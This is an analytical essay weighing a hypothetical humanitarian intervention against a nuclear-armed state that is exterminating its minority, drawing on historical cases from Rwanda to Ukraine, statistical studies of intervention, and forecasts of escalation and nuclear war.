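Vitoria's dismissal of consent is reasonable for small children, who cannot consent, but applied to adults it makes their wishes irrelevant to a war that may kill them. Later writers gave those wishes more weight. Beitz mentions the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, author of *The Law of Nations* (1758), who held that a state might be justified in intervening when an oppressed people asks for help, because the request shows that the unity of their state has dissolved. The Commission treats the victims' support as one test of whether an intervening state has the right intention.

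An intervention by definition lacks the consent of the target's government, and McMahan (2009), in *Humanitarian intervention, consent, and proportionality*, classifies force used with that consent as assistance. The victims may still consent to an intervention or refuse it. As Mueller explains, McMahan judges killing in war by analogy with killing in domestic society. Most people think it wrong there to defend a competent adult who clearly refuses help, especially by a method that might kill him. By the same analogy, victims who understand the danger and refuse a rescue have a strong claim that outsiders should respect their refusal.

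Jonathan Parry, in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017), considers the problem that members of a group may disagree about whether to accept help. Suppose A could poll B's minority, and ten million of the thirty million said no. They could refuse rescue for themselves but not for the other twenty million. Their refusal would still matter if A's bombs would endanger them. McMahan has argued elsewhere that people who stand to gain from a rescue can fairly bear some of its risks, but A would have to justify endangering those who have refused rescue much as it would justify endangering bystanders.

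A cannot poll people in a death camp, so it will often have to infer what they would say from what they stand to gain or lose. Take a camp of 10,000 prisoners, all of whom will die within a month. If A bombed the fences and guardhouses, it would kill 500 of them, and 4,000 would escape for good. Each prisoner would exchange certain death for a 40% chance of life, and the 5% who died under the bombs would lose a few weeks at most. Unless the prisoners have said otherwise, A can reasonably presume that they would agree. Other members of the minority are hiding in the cities, where half of them would survive if there were no raid. If the raid made B's police search harder and cut their chances to 30%, they would have good reason to object. One raid can help some victims and harm others, so A should not treat the wishes of whichever group it can reach as the wishes of all.

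When a government has not consulted the victims, its plans often mention them only as a total, and the people who speak for them live safely abroad. Such spokesmen can be honest and still misjudge what the victims want. In June 1944 the leaders of the Jewish Agency, which represented the Jews of Palestine, decided not to ask the Allies to bomb Auschwitz, partly because the bombs might kill Jewish prisoners. Within weeks, as the leaders learned more about the camp, their representatives in London asked for the bombing. That August, American aircraft attacked the factory complex at Auschwitz where many of the prisoners worked. Elie Wiesel, one of those prisoners, recalled in his memoir *Night* that they were not afraid of the bombs, because they no longer feared that kind of death.

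## Estimating how many people an intervention would save

Victims who agree to a risky rescue are trusting the rescuers' estimate of what it will achieve. The benefit of an intervention is the number of people who would have died without it minus the number who die with it, and nobody can observe both numbers. If A bombs the camps and twenty million of the minority survive, A will never know how many would have survived without the bombing. Social scientists call this the counterfactual problem. A cannot assume that B would have killed all thirty million, because governments that begin an extermination do not always finish it. Some lose wars or fall to coups, and a few slow down voluntarily.

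In *Humanitarian Military Intervention*, the political scientist Taylor Seybolt (2007) tried to estimate how many lives were saved by 17 military operations of the 1990s. He established what people were dying of, compared death rates before and after the troops arrived, checked that the troops had done something that could have caused the change, and projected what would have happened without them. In July 1994, for example, cholera and dysentery broke out among Rwandan refugees around Goma, in what was then Zaire. During the first month, about 19.5 people in every 10,000 died each day. By mid-September the rate was below one. American troops had set up water purification units, flown in a large pump and carried samples to laboratories, so Seybolt gave them part of the credit for saving thousands of people, though he did not say how much. Aid agencies were also treating the sick, and epidemics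 usually fade eventually.

Seybolt counted only short-term effects, because the longer the period, the more an estimator has to guess about what would have happened without the intervention. This method is sound, but any estimate of lives saved depends on the period counted, and a short one can leave out most of the deaths. He credits a French operation in Rwanda in the summer of 1994 with saving between 13,000 and 20,000 people. The same operation gave the leaders of the genocide cover to escape into Zaire, where their presence helped to cause two wars that killed more than three million people, mostly through disease.

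### Rwanda

Rwanda's government was about the weakest any rescuer might have faced. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the aircraft carrying the country's president, a member of the Hutu majority. Hutu extremists then set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority, and within about 100 days soldiers, militiamen and ordinary villagers had killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people. The UN Security Council responded by withdrawing most of the roughly 2,500 peacekeepers already in the country.

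The force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, maintained that with enough troops and the right orders he could have prevented most of the killing. Feil (1998) drew on a panel of senior officers who assessed this claim, and concluded in *Preventing Genocide* that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers, sent between 7 and 21 April, "could have significantly altered the outcome of the conflict". They would have seized key points across the country, calmed the capital and kept the violence from spreading to the countryside.

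Alan Kuperman, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, replied that the killing did not spread in this way. Massacres began in most of the country almost at once, and by his estimate about 250,000 Tutsi, half of the eventual dead, had died by 21 April. An American division of 13,500 troops with 200 helicopters weighs about 26,550 tons, and the region's airfields could have handled perhaps 800 tons a day, so he calculated that the airlift alone would have taken 33 days. Kuperman thinks President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide before about 20 April. He estimates that troops sent then would have stopped the large massacres between 15 and 25 May, and that about 275,000 Tutsi would have survived instead of 150,000. A smaller force of 6,000, kept away from the ongoing civil war, would have saved about 100,000. Air power alone might have saved 75,000.

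In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, Alison Des Forges (2000) disputed the date. She argued that by 8 April American officials knew that extremists had seized power and that soldiers were killing Tutsi in the capital and elsewhere.

On Kuperman's figures, about 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, so sending the same force twelve days sooner would have saved at most another 25,000. Most of the victims died before any army could have arrived from overseas, so only soldiers already in Rwanda, or very near it, could have saved them. Des Forges's more important claim is that the peacekeepers and the roughly 1,000 French and Belgian troops who flew in to evacuate foreigners in the first week of the genocide could have deterred the killers by acting promptly. She also thought that firm protests from abroad would have helped. Twice, outraged telephone calls from foreign governments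 led the organisers to halt attacks on hundreds of Tutsi in a Kigali hotel. Tripodi argues in *Rwanda 1994* (2025) that the peacekeepers could have stopped the genocide with the men and ammunition they had, if their senior officers had treated 7 April as a military emergency rather than a diplomatic one. Kuperman considers this kind of claim wishful, because Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the evacuation troops by five to one.

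The organisers of the Rwandan genocide seldom carried out large massacres where foreigners were watching, and Seybolt credits some 450 remaining peacekeepers with saving most of the 20,000 Tutsi who survived in Kigali. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign that a force with proper orders could have rescued many more people. Kuperman, however, thinks the killers held back to avoid provoking an intervention, and would have had no reason to wait once one was on its way. They did hurry to finish when the Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Army approached. Those rebels eventually defeated the government and ended the genocide, and by Seybolt's count they saved 65,000 to 70,000 people, more than the UN and French troops together.

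For A, Kuperman's worry is the more serious one. A few hundred of A's soldiers guarding a stadium would not frighten B's government, which has nuclear missiles, and B could speed up the killing as soon as it saw A mobilise.

### Kosovo and Libya

Serbia in 1999 was a stronger opponent than Rwanda, though NATO could bomb it with little fear of being bombed back. Serbian forces had been fighting Albanian separatists in the province of Kosovo and attacking Albanian civilians. NATO began bombing on 24 March to make them stop. Serbian forces then drove more than 90% of Kosovo's people from their homes and killed 10,000 to 12,000 Albanians, far more than in the previous year. After eleven weeks Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, gave in, and most of the refugees went home. The war ended with a standoff between Russian and NATO troops at Pristina airport.

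Seybolt estimates that the bombing saved no lives. He blames the Serbian government for the expulsions, which it had prepared in advance, but he thinks the bombing strongly influenced their timing and intensity. The bombing also killed between 400 and 600 Serbian civilians. Benjamin Valentino (2011), in *The True Costs of Humanitarian Intervention*, notes that to limit their own losses, NATO's pilots flew above 10,000 feet, where they could do little to protect anyone on the ground. The best argument against Seybolt's estimate is that Milosevic might otherwise have done as much harm, or more, over a longer period, which Seybolt accepts is possible. The episode is still a warning to A that men with rifles can empty a village in an afternoon, weeks before bombing changes a government's mind.

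The dispute over Libya is about whether Muammar Qaddafi's forces would have carried out a massacre in Benghazi without the intervention. His army was approaching the rebel city when Western aircraft began attacking his forces on 19 March 2011. Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO, and James Stavridis, its military commander, later credited the campaign with saving "tens of thousands" of lives, a claim repeated in Slate's *Military interventions increase civilian deaths* (2013). Kuperman disagrees, arguing in a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center that Qaddafi had already regained most of the country and that NATO kept helping the rebels even when they refused ceasefires. He estimates that the intervention made the war about six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the evidence did not support the claim that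 Qaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi.

Kuperman's estimate, however, assumes that Qaddafi's army would have behaved fairly well after winning. Nobody can check this, and Qaddafi had promised to show the rebels no mercy. Intervening early can save the most people, but it also makes it hardest to prove that anyone was in danger. A would not have this problem, because B's government has already killed a great many people.

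### Three wars between neighbours

In the 1970s, three governments invaded neighbours that were killing people on a much larger scale than Serbia or Libya. All three won, and those killings stopped. The death tolls are rough estimates, and some are still disputed.

| | Cambodia | East Pakistan | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervener | Vietnam | India | Tanzania |
| Deaths before the intervention | 1.5 to 2 million in under four years | Several hundred thousand in nine months; Bangladesh says three million | 100,000 to 500,000 in eight years |
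| Intervener's soldiers killed | At least 15,000, most of them during the occupation | 3,000 to 3,800 | About 370 |
| Opposing soldiers killed | Tens of thousands | 6,000 to 9,000 | About 1,000 Ugandans and 600 Libyans |
| Time from invasion to fall of the capital | Two weeks | Two weeks | About five months |

One way to avoid the counterfactual problem is to ask how much longer the killing would have had to continue without the war for the war to have saved more people than it killed.

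Vietnam was much stronger than Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that took power in Cambodia in April 1975, had emptied the cities and caused the deaths of about a fifth of the population through execution, overwork and hunger. Vietnam invaded for its own security, not to stop these deaths. Khmer Rouge troops had been raiding Vietnamese border villages, and in April 1978 they murdered more than 3,000 people in one of them, Ba Chuc. Vietnam also feared being encircled by China, Cambodia's patron. It invaded on 25 December 1978 with about 150,000 troops, took the capital on 7 January and installed a friendly government.

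On 17 February 1979 China attacked Vietnam with at least 200,000 troops, who captured several border towns and left within a month. Tens of thousands of soldiers from the two sides may have died. Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union the previous November, which probably helped to keep the attack limited. Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia until 1989, fighting Khmer Rouge guerrillas based along the Thai border. For much of that time the Khmer Rouge and its allies kept Cambodia's seat at the UN, because China, the United States and others would not accept a government that Vietnam had installed.

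The Khmer Rouge had caused nearly 9,000 deaths a week. If the invasion, the occupation and China's attack killed 100,000 people, Vietnam saved lives on balance if deaths under the Khmer Rouge would have continued at that rate for another three months. Hunger killed perhaps 300,000 more Cambodians in 1979 and 1980, mainly because the Khmer Rouge had ruined the country's farming. Even if all those deaths count against Vietnam, the Khmer Rouge would have had to continue at the same rate for only ten or eleven months. It is hard to believe that they would have stopped sooner. But much of the harm to Vietnam came from China, so a rescuer must consider the strength of its target's allies as well as that of the target.

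India and Pakistan were closer in strength, except in the east, where Pakistan's army was 1,600 kilometres from home among people who hated it. A party from East Pakistan had won the national election of December 1970. On 25 March 1971 the army, which West Pakistanis dominated, began killing the party's supporters, along with students and Hindus. About ten million refugees crossed into India. Walzer thought they gave India a just cause. India also had practical motives, because feeding the refugees was expensive and it wanted to break up its main rival. It armed Bengali guerrillas, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in August and prepared to attack in winter, when snow would block the passes from China. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, which let India describe the war as self-defence. Pakistan's eastern army surrendered thirteen days later. The United States, which backed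 Pakistan, sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal but did not use it.

If the army had killed 300,000 people, it had killed about 8,000 a week on average, and at that rate it would have taken less than two more weeks to kill more people than the number of soldiers who died in the war. The killing had probably slowed since the spring, but even at a quarter of the average rate this would have taken only seven weeks. After the war, Bengalis killed thousands of Biharis, an Urdu-speaking minority whom they accused of helping the army. Bangladesh, the new state, suffered a famine in 1974 and a bloody coup in 1975. Still, this is probably the clearest case of a war that saved many more people than it killed. A similar intervention would be far more dangerous now, because Pakistan's leaders decided to seek nuclear weapons within weeks of the defeat, and both India and Pakistan now have them.

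Tanzania and Uganda were the most evenly matched of these neighbours. They had roughly 17 and 12 million people, and Uganda had Soviet tanks and jet fighters. Idi Amin had ruled Uganda since 1971, and his security forces had killed perhaps 300,000 people. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, loathed him and had given refuge to Milton Obote, the president Amin overthrew. But Nyerere went to war only after Amin's troops invaded Tanzania's Kagera region in October 1978 and killed about 1,500 civilians. The Tanzanians expelled them and marched into Uganda with a small force of exiles. Libya sent Amin about 2,500 troops, but Kampala fell in April 1979.

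The two armies had looked fairly equal on paper, but few Ugandans were willing to die for Amin. This should not reassure A much, because B's government could do A terrible harm even if most of its army deserted. A few hundred loyal officers would be enough to launch its missiles.

It is also unclear how many lives the Tanzanians saved overall. Obote returned to power after a disputed election in 1980, and between 100,000 and 500,000 people died in the civil war that followed, up to 1986, about as many as died under Amin. Tanzania ended Amin's killing, but nobody can say whether fewer Ugandans died in the 1980s than would have died if he had stayed.

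### The war against Germany

The Second World War is the main example of a war between powers of similar strength during a genocide. *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy*, an essay from the American Social Science Research Council, describes how visitors to the Holocaust museum in Washington begin in the position of the American soldiers who liberated Dachau. It argues that this moment has taught people to think that foreign armies ought to end genocides.

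The Allies did not fight to stop the extermination of the Jews. Britain and France declared war in September 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland, almost two years before the Nazis began the systematic killing. The Soviet Union fought because Germany invaded it, and the United States entered the war after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. The Allies publicly condemned the extermination in December 1942, but their main response was to try to win the war as soon as they could.

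The Allied victory ended the Holocaust, but only after about six million Jews had died. In January 1942 Nazi officials had listed eleven million Jews they meant to kill, and German planners also expected tens of millions of Slavs to starve or leave their homes. Germany's defeat therefore saved an enormous number of people. The whole war killed 60 million people or more, including those Germany and Japan murdered.

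The rescue came too late for most of the Jews it might have saved. The historian Christopher Browning calculated that in mid-March 1942 between 75 and 80% of the Holocaust's eventual victims were still alive, and that eleven months later the same proportion were dead. The Allies did not land in Normandy until June 1944. As in Rwanda, the killers were much faster than the armies that stopped them. The war had also made genocide on that scale possible, because Germany's conquests put millions more Jews in its power. Before the war, Valentino points out, the Nazis had encouraged Jews to emigrate, and about 70% of Germany's Jews eventually got out.

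The Allies were already fighting Germany, so trying to stop the Holocaust carried no added risk of war. They would have faced something like A's choice if Hitler had murdered only Germany's Jews and left his neighbours alone, and nothing they did in the 1930s suggests they would have fought. The Allies ended the killing by occupying all of Germany. A could not do that to B, because B would launch its missiles long before A's troops reached its capital.

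### Statistical studies

A statistical study depends less on any one disputed case. In 2005 the political scientist Matthew Krain published a study of whether foreign military intervention reduced the severity of genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) between 1955 and 1997. ScienceBlog's *Direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide* reports that only interventions that openly challenged the killers appeared to work, and that even one country or organisation made a measurable difference. These interventions generally did not make matters worse for the victims. *Genocide and Statistics* (2005), a summary on the blog Demagogue, adds that each further intervener raised the chance of saving lives, while impartial missions had no such effect.

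Krain's measure of severity is coarse. It uses data compiled by another political scientist, Barbara Harff, which include about three dozen episodes for those years. Her scale sorts each year's deaths into eleven levels, and a drop of one level usually means roughly half as many deaths. The top level begins at 256,000 deaths a year. B's government is killing 5.2 million people a year, so A could prevent 95% of those deaths and B would still be in the top level.

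Jacob Kathman and Reed Wood reached a different conclusion in *Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill* (2011), which used data for 1955 to 2005. They found that intervention tends to increase the killing at first, because outsiders need time to convince the killers that they won't give up. In the long run, impartial missions reduced the killing most. The disagreement with Krain may come partly from the different time spans, and with so few episodes a handful of cases can change the result. Kathman, Wood and Stephen Gent also studied civil wars in general, and found that governments killed about 40% more civilians when outsiders supported rebels. Slate publicised this finding in August 2013, when Western governments were considering an attack on Syria.

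It is unclear how far these averages apply to B. An army that cannot catch rebels may massacre the villagers who feed them, and may stop when the rebellion ends. B's government has no rebellion to defeat and is killing people as an end in itself. Peace Science Digest describes research by Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman on whether the type of atrocity affects which responses work. If it does, an average over expulsions, reprisals and exterminations may not be a good guide to any of them.

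Valentino estimates what interventions cost per life saved. The United States spent more than $7 billion on its intervention in Somalia in the early 1990s, which probably saved between 10,000 and 25,000 people, at a cost of $280,000 to $700,000 each. For Bosnia, he estimates $120,000 a life even on the assumption, very favourable to intervention, that a quarter of its two million Muslims would otherwise have died. Measles vaccination saves a life for about $224. Valentino concludes that Americans could save far more people by paying for public health, disaster relief and help for refugees.

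Valentino is right that the money would save more people if it were spent on vaccines. But vaccines will not help anyone in B's camps, and a government that decides against a war seldom spends the savings on children's clinics. If a war cost A $10 trillion and saved 28 million people, A would spend about $360,000 per person saved, which is within Valentino's range for Somalia. The other harms he describes matter more to A than the money, because they reduce the number of people saved. American and UN troops killed at least 500 Somalis in one day in October 1993. In 1995, Croatian forces with American backing drove more than 100,000 Serbs from their homes and killed hundreds of civilians.

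### Whether the hope of rescue costs lives

Kuperman also argues that the prospect of intervention can get people killed. A weak minority would not normally rebel against a strong state, because it would lose. If its leaders expect foreigners to intervene once the state retaliates, a revolt looks more promising and the retaliation becomes useful to them. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people with cover may take less care.

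Some of the rebels in Kosovo reasoned this way. Seybolt quotes one of their leaders, Hashim Thaci, who admitted, "We knew we were endangering a great number of civilian lives." Valentino gives the example of Iraq in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Many Kurds and Shiites rose up expecting American help that never came, and Saddam's forces killed perhaps 20,000 Kurds and between 30,000 and 60,000 Shiites.

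Des Forges objected that the argument does not fit Rwanda, where Tutsi civilians were not a party to the war and had provoked nobody. The same is true of the Jews of Europe. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied to Kuperman in 2012 that rebellions and mass killings had not become more common as support for intervention grew, though they should have if the effect were large. Kuperman's argument seems right about some armed groups but wrong as a general explanation of why governments exterminate people. He proposes that outsiders refuse to help rebels unless the state's response is grossly disproportionate, and B's treatment of its minority would easily meet that exception. The main danger for A is a repetition of Iraq. If A's broadcasts encourage the prisoners to revolt and its forces then stay at home, A will have made the prisoners' deaths more likely.

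### Why past successes say little about equals

Of Seybolt's 17 operations, nine saved lives, four failed and four had mixed results. A would be seriously mistaken to infer that it has about an even chance of success, because of the selection problem: governments choose where to intervene, and they mostly choose opponents they expect to beat. Seybolt acknowledges that all the targets were near the bottom of the hierarchy of power, apart from Iraq, which had just lost a war. He thought an intervention to protect the Chechens from Russia would have been a disaster. Brookings' *Doing It Right* likewise recommends acting where "intervention is unlikely to create great-power conflicts".

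Many of the nine successes are also unlike anything A is considering. Four of them only delivered aid, and three of those took place across a border from the killing. Seybolt counts four of the five operations to defeat the killers as successes, but one of the four is the bombing of Serbia, which by his own estimate saved nobody. Rwandan rebels carried out another. The third is East Timor in 1999, which *The Ethics of Armed Humanitarian Intervention* (Coady 2002) does not count as an intervention because Indonesia's government agreed to let in the Australian-led force. The fourth is Bosnia in 1995, where NATO bombed Serb forces with the Bosnian government's approval while local armies advanced on the ground.

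Definitions can also hide failures. Coady criticises the legal philosopher Fernando Tesón for suggesting that foreign troops who abuse their power are not engaged in humanitarian intervention. That definition makes the record of humanitarian interventions look excellent by excluding the worst ones.

The 1990s were also unusual. Valentino (2012) notes in *The Perils of Limited Humanitarian Intervention* that humanitarian missions were more frequent than in any earlier era and much more likely to involve military force. The collapse of the Soviet Union had just removed one of the main constraints on sending American troops abroad. In 1956, when that constraint was still in place, Western governments did not send troops to defend Hungary against the Soviet army.

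Comparing these interventions with atrocities where outsiders held back does not solve the problem. Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution against the Syrian government in February 2012. Adams (2015), in *Failure to Protect*, reports that deaths then rose from about 1,000 a month to about 5,000 during that year, and argues that the Council's inaction emboldened the killers. The inaction may have had that effect, but a civil war was spreading at the same time and would probably have killed many of those people anyway. Attacking a government that Russia was supplying might also have led to something worse.

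Outsiders also hold back for reasons other than fear of a great power. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher after besieging it for about eighteen months. Researchers at Yale had followed the siege by satellite and warned of a massacre. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days. No foreign government sent troops to protect the city, even though the group had no nuclear weapons and no great power had promised to fight for it. Outsiders did not care enough to accept the burden of intervening. A comparison that treats Syria and El Fasher alike as cases without intervention therefore mixes fear of a great power with lack of concern.

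Suppose outsiders intervened against twenty weak governments, succeeded fourteen times, and left ten strong governments alone. Their success rate would be 70% no matter how often attacks on the strong governments would have worked. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this selection by comparing similar cases that outsiders treated differently, such as two weak governments, only one of which they attacked. They cannot do this for nuclear-armed governments, because nobody has ever invaded one to stop a mass killing.

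### A rough estimate for A and B

A's government still needs figures, even if it has to guess them. Suppose it estimates that, without an intervention, there is a 60% chance that B will kill all thirty million and a 40% chance that a coup or a change of policy will end the killing halfway. It should then expect 24 million deaths if it does nothing. Suppose also that an intervention has a 10% chance of success and takes ten weeks, during which B doubles the pace of killing. Two million people would die even if the intervention succeeded.

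The result depends heavily on what happens if the intervention fails. If B then carries on as it would have anyway, the expected number of deaths is 21.8 million, and the intervention saves 2.2 million people on average. But a failed attack might rally B's people behind their government, as NATO's bombing at first rallied many Serbs behind Milosevic, and so remove any chance of a coup. In that case the expected number of deaths is 27.2 million, and the intervention causes 3.2 million more deaths on average. A would then need a better than 21% chance of success to help the minority at all.

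A can be more confident about smaller operations. On the same assumptions, each member of the minority has an 80% chance of dying if A does nothing, so smuggling 50,000 of them out would save about 40,000, provided B did not take revenge on the rest. None of these estimates includes deaths in a general war.

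## Estimating the risk of a devastating war

A's government would not choose a general war, and B's probably would not either. But a few raids on death camps could still lead to one, through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable to the people who took them.

### How a rescue could become a general war

Suppose A decides to bomb the fences and guardhouses of B's camps. The camps lie behind B's air defences, so A attacks some radars and missile batteries first. B shoots down several bombers, captures two crews and strikes the base they came from, killing 400 of A's soldiers. A now has a reason to hit back that has nothing to do with the minority, and B has its own dead to avenge. The fighting can grow even if neither government wants a bigger war, because each sees its own attacks as retaliation.

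A direct clash becomes much more dangerous once either side fears a nuclear first strike. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who described how mutual alarm could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Suppose B's generals expect B to lose 60% of its people if A strikes first, 40% if B strikes first, and nobody if neither side strikes. They do better to wait unless they think the chance of an attack by A is above two in three. If A has hidden its weapons so well that striking first would only cut B's losses from 60% to 57%, they do better to wait unless they think that chance is above 95%.

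A and B both hide their weapons, so each has good reason to wait. But a rescue could weaken that reason. Some of the radars A destroys may be the ones B uses to watch for nuclear attack. If A also jams B's military communications, B will see what it would expect to see in the first minutes of a first strike.

Frightened governments also make more mistakes. In Schelling's model they switch on extra, less reliable warning systems, which makes them less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to get a false alarm. In January 2018 officials in Hawaii mistakenly announced a North Korean missile attack. The American government did not overreact, because other sensors showed nothing, the officials quickly admitted their mistake and nobody really expected North Korea to attack. The National Academies point out that none of these safeguards would be as strong in North Korea, where an officer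 who admits an error may face worse than losing his job. B's officers may be in a similar position when A's bombers are overhead.

Public commitments make it harder to back down, because a government may fight on to protect its reputation long after its original aim has stopped being worth fighting for. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that the United States would act if Cuba acquired the means to attack it. When Soviet missiles turned up there a few weeks later, he felt bound by his own warning. B's government has already said that it will treat any interference as an act of war, so if A smuggles out a hundred people and B does nothing, B will have shown that it was bluffing. A's reputation would suffer in the same way if it promised the minority that it would end the killing and then gave up after losing twenty aircraft.

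B can also threaten A by deliberately raising the risk of war. Schelling compared this to a man who could not credibly threaten to jump off a cliff, but could move closer to the edge and raise the chance of slipping. B might let officers in the field decide when to fire short-range nuclear weapons. The threat is believable because B's leaders would no longer fully control what happened, so A could not rely on them staying calm to prevent a nuclear war.

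Finally, a government that expects to be overthrown has less reason to hold back. Deterrence depends on the other side preferring restraint, and rulers who expect to be executed if they lose may not. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which experts and experienced forecasters worked through hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Those discussing China thought a conflict that threatened the regime, such as a lost war over Taiwan, was especially likely to escalate. They worried less about a succession struggle in Beijing because they expected outsiders to be careful.

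This gives A a practical reason to keep its aims as narrow as its just cause, and to tell B that it does not want a change of government. B's rulers may not believe this, because they have killed millions of people and would expect a trial if they lost power.

Even the use of nuclear weapons would not always lead to general war. The Carnegie participants generally thought that an adversary would most probably cross the nuclear threshold with a test or a demonstration, and that the United States would be unlikely to respond with a nuclear explosion of its own. They disagreed about much of what might follow, including whether a non-nuclear attack on a country's nuclear forces could provoke it to strike an American state. That disagreement matters to A because the radars and bases it would want to destroy may be part of B's nuclear forces.

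### Hungary, Pristina and Ukraine

On 23 October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government. Soviet troops fought them, began to pull out of Budapest, and then returned in force on 4 November. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled the country. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and its officials had talked for years about liberating Eastern Europe, but President Eisenhower sent no troops. He asked his advisers whether Soviet leaders, seeing their position in the region collapse, might resort to extreme measures, even a world war. His secretary of state then said publicly that the United States did not see the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies, and American diplomats made sure Soviet leaders knew of the statement.

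Eisenhower feared cornering a government that thought its survival was at stake, and Soviet records suggest that he had reason to. On 30 October the Soviet leaders were inclined to withdraw from Hungary, but the next day they changed their minds, and Nikita Khrushchev argued that leaving would encourage the Western powers. If the West had intervened, they might have backed down or they might have fought harder. Eisenhower also held back because Hungary was hard to reach except through neutral Austria or communist countries, and because Britain and France were busy attacking Egypt.

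The standoff at Pristina in June 1999 was much smaller. NATO had just won its war over Kosovo and was about to send in peacekeepers when about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airport. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways to stop Russia flying in reinforcements. The British general in charge on the ground, Mike Jackson, refused, and by his own account told Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." The British government supported Jackson. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria kept Russian transport aircraft out of their airspace, and the stranded Russians ran short of supplies. Within days the two sides agreed that Russian troops would join the peacekeeping force.

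The standoff at Pristina probably never came close to starting a world war. But NATO, which had been fighting Serbia, ended up facing Russian soldiers because both had orders to hold the same airfield. One general helped calm the situation by refusing to carry out a risky plan, but A cannot count on every officer on both sides to be as cautious. In a war between A and B, their forces would also meet in many places at once.

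The danger in Ukraine was plain from the start. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. Ukraine asked NATO for a no-fly zone to stop Russia bombing its cities, but NATO refused on 4 March. Its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said NATO pilots would have to shoot down Russian aircraft, which could lead to a full-scale war in Europe. NATO would probably also have had to destroy air defences inside Russia and Belarus that could hit aircraft over much of Ukraine. The United States postponed a routine test of a long-range missile so that Russia would not misread it. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons but kept their own forces out of the fighting.

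The fear of escalation in Ukraine lasted for years. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, American intelligence in autumn 2022 put the chance that Putin would use battlefield nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians retreated across the river that November without being surrounded, so nobody can check that estimate. Russia loosened its official conditions for using nuclear weapons in November 2024. In September 2025 NATO aircraft shot down Russian drones that had flown into Poland, and Poland's foreign minister suggested that NATO reconsider protecting part of Ukraine's airspace. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops to Ukraine, but only after a ceasefire, and Russia said it would treat any such troops as legitimate targets.

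A can learn a lot from these episodes about what leaders feared, but very little about how likely a general war was. For example, Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but that may be because it was bluffing or because NATO kept its aircraft out of Ukrainian airspace.

### How deadly great-power wars have been

The table gives rough deaths, including civilians where estimates exist, in some wars between great powers.

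| War | Main opponents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1803–1815 | France against Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia | 3.5 to 6 million |
| Crimean War, 1853–1856 | Russia against Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire | At least 500,000, mostly from disease |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870–1871 | France against Prussia and its German allies | About 180,000 soldiers |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | Germany and its allies against France, Britain, Russia and others | 15 to 20 million |
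| Second World War, 1939–1945 | Germany and Japan against the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States, China and others | 60 million or more |
| Korean War, 1950–1953 | China and North Korea against the United States, South Korea and others | 2 to 3 million |

The largest of these wars killed more than 300 times as many people as the smallest. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large once they had begun. The sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by about the same factor. For wars between states, that factor is only three or four. Wars that kill a million soldiers are therefore uncommon, but much more common than people who have seen mainly small wars would expect.

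Braumoeller estimates that a war between states has about an even chance of becoming as deadly as the Gulf War of 1990–1991, which killed perhaps 20,000 to 35,000 people. The chance that it will be as devastating for its soldiers as the First World War is about 2%. A 2% chance of ten million deaths amounts to 200,000 expected deaths, so a government that plans for the typical war will leave out most of the expected harm.

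Most of the wars in Braumoeller's data involved no nuclear weapons, and many were between unequal states. Direct fights between nuclear-armed states have so far stayed small. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought near Kargil in 1999 and fired missiles and drones at each other for four days in May 2025. This is mildly encouraging, because leaders on both sides wanted to avoid general war. But three cases are weak evidence. If each had carried a one in five chance of general war, there would still have been about a 50% chance that all three ended without one.

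### Forecasts of nuclear war

In the largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and related subjects, and 41 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert put this at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. A sample of the American public put it at 10%.

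Their paper also collects earlier surveys, which asked about different events over different periods. If a risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *n* years is equivalent to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). The table uses this formula to make the estimates easier to compare.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
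| Security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
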